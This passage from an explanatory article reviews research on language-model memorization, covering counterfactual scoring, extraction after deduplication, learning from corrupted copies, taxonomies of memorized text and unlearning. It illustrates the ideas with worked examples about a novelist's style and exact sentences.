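The first term is the average accuracy of models trained with $x$, and the second is the average for models trained without it. Suppose models trained on one of Hester Vane's novels correctly predict 80% of the tokens on a page, and models trained without the novel predict 45%. The page then scores 0.35. The subtraction removes whatever a model could have predicted from its general knowledge of English or from Vane's other books.

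For each of three collections (general web pages, news and Wikipedia), the researchers trained 400 small models of about 112 million parameters each. Each model received a random quarter of about two million documents, so each document was in the training data of about 100 models and missing from about 300. The researchers could therefore use the same 400 models to score every document in the collection, without retraining a model for each one.

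The highest scores went to unusual text, such as a news item in all capitals, which scored 0.65. A report about a suspended student in Texas scored 0.28. Two articles about stock options, identical except for details such as the company, dates and prices, each scored about 0.04. Models that had not seen one of these articles could predict it from the others.

In all three collections, the small models predicted 16 to 17 percentage points more tokens correctly in training documents than in unseen ones, so the average document must have scored about 0.16. These numbers would probably be lower for a large modern model, because the small models were trained for 60 passes over their data and developers usually train large models for far fewer.

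Memorized text can still score low. If a thousand websites carry the first chapter of a famous novel, removing one copy from the training data changes almost nothing, so the chapter would score close to zero even if every model could recite it. To find out whether a model memorized the novel, researchers would have to remove every copy, along with the long quotations in reviews and study guides. Very difficult documents also scored low, because even the models trained on them did not learn them well.

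The same subtraction can help trace an output to its source. Zhang and colleagues define *counterfactual influence* as how much a model's predictions for one text change when a different text is left out of training. If leaving out Vane's novel made the rent sentence much less likely, the novel would probably be the source, even though it doesn't contain the sentence word for word.

### Text that survived removal

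In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) removed all the text a model could recite from the training data, then retrained the model. They trained four models with the GPT-2 architecture, the largest with 2.8 billion parameters, on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages.

Researchers took the first 50 tokens of every training document, gave each model the first 25 and checked whether greedy decoding produced the other 25 exactly. The 1.6-billion-parameter model completed 151,598 of these sequences. The researchers then deleted the completed sequences from the training data, trained new models from scratch and repeated the test. When they deleted only exact copies of the 50 tokens, the new models still completed as many as 40% of the deleted sequences.

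Most of the examples the researchers print are web boilerplate. One is from a genealogy site whose pages repeat the same questions about where a family came from, what its coat of arms looks like and when it first arrived somewhere. The prompt contained the surname Ragsdale, and the model continued with those questions about the Ragsdales. Deleting that sequence left similar pages about other families in the data, so a model could learn the questions from those pages and take the surname from the prompt. The researchers took a few random sequences that the model still completed after they were deleted, searched the data for close variants, and found some for every one.

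Stricter filters deleted any stretch of training text that shared a shorter run of tokens with a completed sequence. With runs of five tokens, only about 1% of the sequences survived, or roughly 1,500 for the 1.6-billion-parameter model. Runs of five tokens are so common in ordinary English that this filter deleted nearly a third of the training data. The surviving sequences were mostly patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. Models trained on other data also completed a larger share of them, as one would expect if the sequences were predictable.

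Liu and colleagues found no "creative generalization", meaning a completion that neither a neighbouring text nor a recognizable pattern could explain. This matters for Vane's sentence about the gulls because, if models often reinvented an author's sentences by learning the style, some original prose should have survived the strict filter. But the evidence is limited. The researchers searched for the sources of only a few survivors, and they tested the openings of web pages, where boilerplate is common, without testing fiction separately. The 40% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often a model could complete passages from a novel it had never seen.

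### Learning a text from damaged copies

Liu and colleagues then tried to teach models a new text without showing them any long stretch of it. They chose three recent passages of about 1,000 characters: part of a newspaper article about the sprinter Noah Lyles, a post by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, and part of a Google blog post about a quantum chip. They made 2,000 damaged copies of each passage and fine-tuned models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families on the copies.

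One way of damaging the copies was to replace tokens with random ones. Two damaged copies of Vane's sentence might read "my father ___ the gulls ___" and "my ___ counted ___ gulls twice", with a random token in each gap. Neither copy is complete, but together they contain the whole sentence. The smallest model tested, with 500 million parameters, reproduced its target word for word after training on copies in which about half the tokens were random.

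Randomly changing letters between upper and lower case also worked well. A model divides "fErRy" into different tokens from "ferry", so a search for matching tokens can fail to link the two. Cutting the text into short pieces surrounded by random tokens worked badly. Most models failed when the pieces were 25 tokens long, and only some succeeded at 100. Larger models were generally better at recovering the text.

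These results show that overlap counts can mislead even with complete access to the training data. Searching an index of the damaged copies could make a model's output look new even though the model learned every word of it from those copies. This is unlikely to happen by accident, since the researchers needed the original text to make the copies, but someone could do it deliberately to hide a text in training data. A milder version may occur naturally when the web contains many badly scanned or transcribed copies of the same book.

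### How close a copy counts as the same text

In *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues dispute that such completions weaken extraction as evidence of memorization. They argue that a near-duplicate of training text is functionally part of the training data, because the model has seen its content. They count a sequence as unseen only if the training data contains nothing within a stated tolerance of it. Deleting exact copies of the Ragsdale page therefore doesn't make it unseen if nearly identical pages remain, and the model may still be completing it from memory.

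For most of the 40%, this reply is convincing, and Liu and colleagues largely agree. They describe many of these cases as members under a different definition, and they report that completion and membership usually go together. They mainly object to defining membership by shared n-grams. The two papers disagree mainly about how much doubt the results should cast on extraction tests.

Near-duplicates cannot explain the last 1% as easily. A 50-token sequence divides into ten blocks of five tokens, so a text that shares no five-token run with it must differ in every block, for a total of at least ten edits. Cooper and colleagues allowed five edits in their near-verbatim test of *The Da Vinci Code*. By that standard, the 1% were unseen, and the models mostly completed them because they were predictable. The conformal test would not mistake these completions for memorization, because unseen sequences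 of the same kind would score just as high.

The damaged copies are a harder case. If half the tokens are random, a copy of a 50-token passage is about 25 edits away from the original. A small edit tolerance would exclude it, even though the model plainly learned the passage from such texts. A tolerance wide enough to include these copies would also include many sentences that share only a template.

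Retraining gives the right answer here only if the researchers remove the right documents. If they removed all 2,000 damaged copies, the model would presumably no longer complete the target, but removing any one of them would have almost no effect, as with copies of a famous chapter. With this causal test, researchers don't have to define similarity between texts to judge the result, but they still need some idea of it to choose which documents to remove.

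### Recitation, reconstruction and recollection

The Ragsdale page, the Roman numerals and the gulls sentence could all pass the same extraction test, so some researchers divide extractable text into kinds. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* proposes three kinds, with a simple rule for each. The study covers sequences for which a Pythia model, given the first 32 tokens, produces the next 32 exactly.

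| Kind | Rule | Typical text |
|---|---|---|
| Recitation | At least six copies in the training data | Licences, liturgy, web page code |
| Reconstruction | Fewer copies, but follows a repeating or counting pattern | Chapter indexes, numbered code |
| Recollection | Everything else | Legal and liturgical text with small variations |

Recollection is the category most relevant to authors who are not famous. If Vane's novel occurs only once or twice in the training data, a model that continues it word for word is recollecting it. Recollected text made up 4.49% of the memorized text in the smallest Pythia model and 11.34% in the largest, which has 12 billion parameters. Recitation was the majority at every size. Reconstruction barely grew with model size, so even small models had learned to count and repeat.

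Current models are much larger than 12 billion parameters. If the trend continues, more of what they store will be text that appeared only a few times in their training data. But a recollected text may not have been rare, because the rules count only exact duplicates. A prayer with many slightly different translations can look rare, for example. The rules also detect only two kinds of pattern, repetition and counting.

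In *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) found that 94% of the sequences memorized by Pythia 6.9B occurred at least once in every five million training examples. The other 6% seemed to be memorized despite being rare. The researchers examined these sequences by hand and identified four reasons for this illusion.

| Type | Share of the rare cases | What happens |
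|---|---|---|
| Template | 54% | The prompt supplies the details, and the model fills in standard wording |
| Variation | 21% | Other copies differ in spacing, punctuation or wording |
| Induction | 17% | The text counts or repeats |
| Composition | 8% | The model combines common patterns as the prompt specifies |

For some of the sequences, a version of the model saved before it was trained on the sequence could already produce it. This form of the causal test needs no retraining, only saved versions of the model and a record of the order of its training data.

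Huang and colleagues also inserted new web text into the training of Pythia models. After seeing a text once, in a training step that processed 128 sequences together, Pythia 6.9B could reproduce a run of only about 12 tokens. When the text's tokens were shuffled, it could reproduce about five. Pythia's original training processed 1,024 sequences per step, which would further weaken the effect of each one. They conclude that models of this size are extremely unlikely to memorize an arbitrary passage word for word after seeing it once. Much larger models may be able to.

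### Sentences partly stored and partly inferred

When the inserted texts occurred repeatedly, the models memorized longer runs of ordinary text than of shuffled text in all but one comparison. Models that had already trained for longer also memorized more. Sensible word order should not help much if a model stores text as arbitrary strings, so the result suggests that a model can use patterns of English it has learned to reproduce part of a memorized sentence.

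Suppose, as an invented example, that a model reproduces a novel's phrase "as if one of them might owe him money", where "them" refers to gulls. The model would need some specific memory of the novel to choose "owe", because few writers would describe a gull as owing money. Once it has written "might owe him", general English makes "money" a likely next word. The whole sentence would pass an extraction test even though the model had stored only part of it.

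Huang and colleagues looked for this inside real models using *interchange interventions*. As a model processes a prompt, it computes a set of numbers for each token at each layer. The researchers replaced one of these sets with numbers computed from unrelated text and checked whether the model still produced the next memorized token. If it did, that token did not depend on the set they had replaced.

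In the first sentence of *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone*, for example, one token depended on the prompt that set off the recitation and another did not. Across the memorized texts, tokens further into the continuation were less likely to depend on the prompt. Some tokens instead depended on nearby grammar, as when a closing bracket depended on the opening bracket or a direct object on the verb before it.

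This doesn't prove that the model inferred every independent token from general English. Once it has recited a few words of a memorized sentence, those words are part of the context and may trigger the next stored word without further help from the prompt. The model may also store the same information in several places, so that replacing one copy has no effect.

Huang and colleagues trained a small model on data with certain sequences inserted and a control model on almost identical data without them. They examined about 2,000 tokens from 120 sequences that the first model had memorized. Given the same preceding text, the control model correctly predicted about 25% of those tokens, so predicting them did not require exposure to the sequences. The figure might well be higher for ordinary prose, because the 120 sequences included shuffled ones that are almost impossible to predict.

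The researchers then copied internal states from the model that had memorized the sequences into the control model. This sometimes made the control model produce the next one or two memorized tokens, but almost never four. In most layers, more than half of the successful transfers still worked when the control model used its own version of the component under test, so the two models evidently shared many of the same mechanisms. A few early layers differed more, and the researchers think these probably store some of the memorized information.

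This may help explain why passages are hard to remove from a trained model. Huang and colleagues tested three published methods on GPT-Neo 125M. After two of them, gradient ascent and sparse fine-tuning, the model still produced the full 50-token continuation from the original prompts in 22% of cases. When the researchers also tried slightly altered prompts, the figure rose to 56%. The third method, which disables selected neurons, worked better against the altered prompts but often made the model repeat itself. No one has yet found a single location in a model that holds a whole passage and nothing else.

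### Different layers for guessing and recalling

Other researchers do find that some kinds of memorized text involve different parts of a model. In *Guess or Recall?*, Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2025) studied attention weights, the numbers that determine how much a model draws on each earlier token when it processes the current one. These weights form a grid that can be displayed as an image. The researchers trained small image-recognition networks to sort these grids into categories of memorized text. They assumed that good categories should be easy to recognize.

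They compared 54 ways of dividing the text, using Pythia models with 2.8 to 12 billion parameters. They scored each division by the F1 score, which combines false alarms and misses, for the category that the networks recognized worst. The division into recitation, reconstruction, recollection and non-memorized text scored 64.7%. The best division scored 89.0% and had only three categories, which were text that the model could largely *guess* from the prompt, other memorized text that it had to *recall*, and non-memorized text. Fewer categories are easier to get right by chance, but the advantage remains after a correction for this. Recollection did not stand out as a separate process.

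Guessed text depended most on attention in the lower layers, often between repeated phrases in the prompt and the continuation. Recalled text depended more on the last layers and on links between neighbouring tokens, while non-memorized text depended more on the middle layers. Dentan and colleagues also cite a study in which switching off attention in the highest layers reduced word-for-word memorization with little harm to general performance.

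These results suggest a partial separation, but they're weaker evidence of separate storage than they may appear. Text in the guessed category has a continuation that resembles its prompt, and repetition leaves a pattern in attention whether or not a model has memorized the text. The image networks may therefore have detected differences in the text as much as differences in memorization. A better test would compare how two models process the same passage when only one was trained on it. The study also didn't examine the feed-forward layers, the other main component of these models, where earlier work had found some stored text.

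The choice of passages can also mislead. An earlier study linked memorization to one attention component in the lower layers. Dentan and colleagues found that 54% of that study's passages were computer code, whose strict syntax makes much of it predictable. The component may therefore contribute more to guessing code than to recalling prose.

### What it would mean to store a style

These experiments with retraining or model internals use web pages, random sequences and passages that many documents repeat, and none of them tests an author's style. *FictionalQA* (2025) states that models very often learn facts and styles without memorizing word for word any document that contains them, but its experiments are mainly about facts.

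Hartmann and colleagues offer a definition instead, based on the mixture formula introduced earlier: a model has memorized an author's style if one component $p_\phi$ of the mixture corresponds to it. They also cite a proof that, under certain technical conditions, a long enough prompt can make a model behave like any one of its components. Bayes' rule shows why. After a prompt $x$, the weight of author $\phi$ changes from $w_\phi$ to

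$$w_\phi(x) = \frac{w_\phi \, p_\phi(x)}{\sum_{\psi} w_\psi \, p_\psi(x)}$$

Suppose Vane's component starts with a weight of one in a million, and each token of a prompt in her style is 1.5 times as probable under her component as under all the others together. After 50 tokens, the odds on her component have grown by a factor of $1.5^{50}$, or about 600 million, so its weight is above 99%. A prompt that only names her works differently, because the model must have learned to connect her name with her prose.

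The formula doesn't say whether a component consists of habits or of stored sentences. A simple extension makes the difference explicit. Let $g$ be a distribution over new sentences in Vane's style, and let $h$ be a distribution over sentences she has published. Her component is then

$$p_{\text{Vane}} = (1-\lambda)\,g + \lambda\,h$$

If a model has memorized the novel, $\lambda$ will be close to 1 after "The ferry was late, and my father counted the". It should be close to 0 if the user asks for a scene in a tax office and Vane never wrote one. The same model can therefore rely mostly on memory for one request and mostly on style for another, and $g$ and $h$ may even supply different words in the same sentence.

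Retraining could separate the contributions of memory and generalization. Researchers would train one set of models on all of Vane's novels, a second on all but one, and a third on none. Each set would then predict the same page of the novel withheld from the second set.

| Training data | Tokens predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| All of Vane's novels | 80% |
| All except the tested novel | 45% |
| None of her novels | 42% |

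The 35-point gap between the first two rows reflects what the models learned from the novel itself, including its names, plot and wording. The three-point gap between the last two rows reflects what they learned about it from her other books. That includes her style but also any subjects she returns to, so to isolate her style, the researchers would need to repeat the comparison on function words alone, as Stropkay and colleagues did.

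The work of Stropkay and colleagues is also the closest existing evidence for the second gap. Zhang and colleagues measured the first gap for web documents. Measuring both gaps on the same pages would show how much style a model learns compared with how much text it stores. The models could be fairly large, since *Hubble* (2025), a suite built for memorization research, includes one with 8.3 billion parameters trained on 500 billion tokens.

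### A range with recognizable ends

In some simple tasks, memorization and generalization are easy to tell apart. Hartmann and colleagues describe an experiment in which Neel Nanda and others trained a small model to add numbers that wrap around like the hours on a clock. The model first memorized the training examples, then learned a general method, and finally lost the memorized answers. It could do without them because one rule gives every correct answer. No rule of Vane's style could generate her exact sentence about the gulls, so a model has to memorize that sentence to reproduce it. Training on her novels therefore favors both learning her style and memorizing her sentences, and the experiments with inserted text suggest that the model uses the two together.

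A model can also retain a passage too weakly to reproduce it. *The archai of palimpsestic memorization* (Christopher Potts, 2026) presents an experiment by Jing Huang in which OLMo 2 7B was trained once on an inserted text. Its average loss on the text fell from about 2.74 to 2.48, then rose slightly and stayed between 2.50 and 2.55 for the rest of the 200 training steps shown. The loss of a comparison model that was not trained on the text stayed near 2.74.

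The difference of 0.2 applies to every token, so it adds up over a passage. Assuming the usual natural logarithms, one exposure makes a 50-token passage $e^{0.2 \times 50}$, or about 22,000, times more probable. The passage would still have a probability of only about $10^{-55}$, so no extraction test would recover it, even though the exposure left a measurable trace.

Such traces may be common. Potts and several colleagues test whether one language model derives from another by checking whether the suspected derivative's probabilities for the original's training texts depend on the order in which the original was trained on them. Later texts leave stronger traces than earlier ones, and the pattern survives further training. Potts compares a model to a palimpsest, a manuscript whose older writing shows faintly under the new, and argues that word-for-word recitation is the extreme case of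 something that happens throughout training. However, the test combines evidence from many texts, so it doesn't show that researchers could detect the trace of any particular one.

Memorization and generalization therefore lie on a range. A passage can leave a stronger or weaker trace in a model, and the model can supply more or fewer of the passage's words from general knowledge of English. In the clear cases, a model that reproduces thousands of words of a novel has stored them, and one that predicts a withheld novel better after training on the author's other books has learned something general. In cases between these, a researcher can decide whether a passage counts as memorized only after choosing how close a copy must be, what unseen text to compare it with and how large a difference in probability to require.
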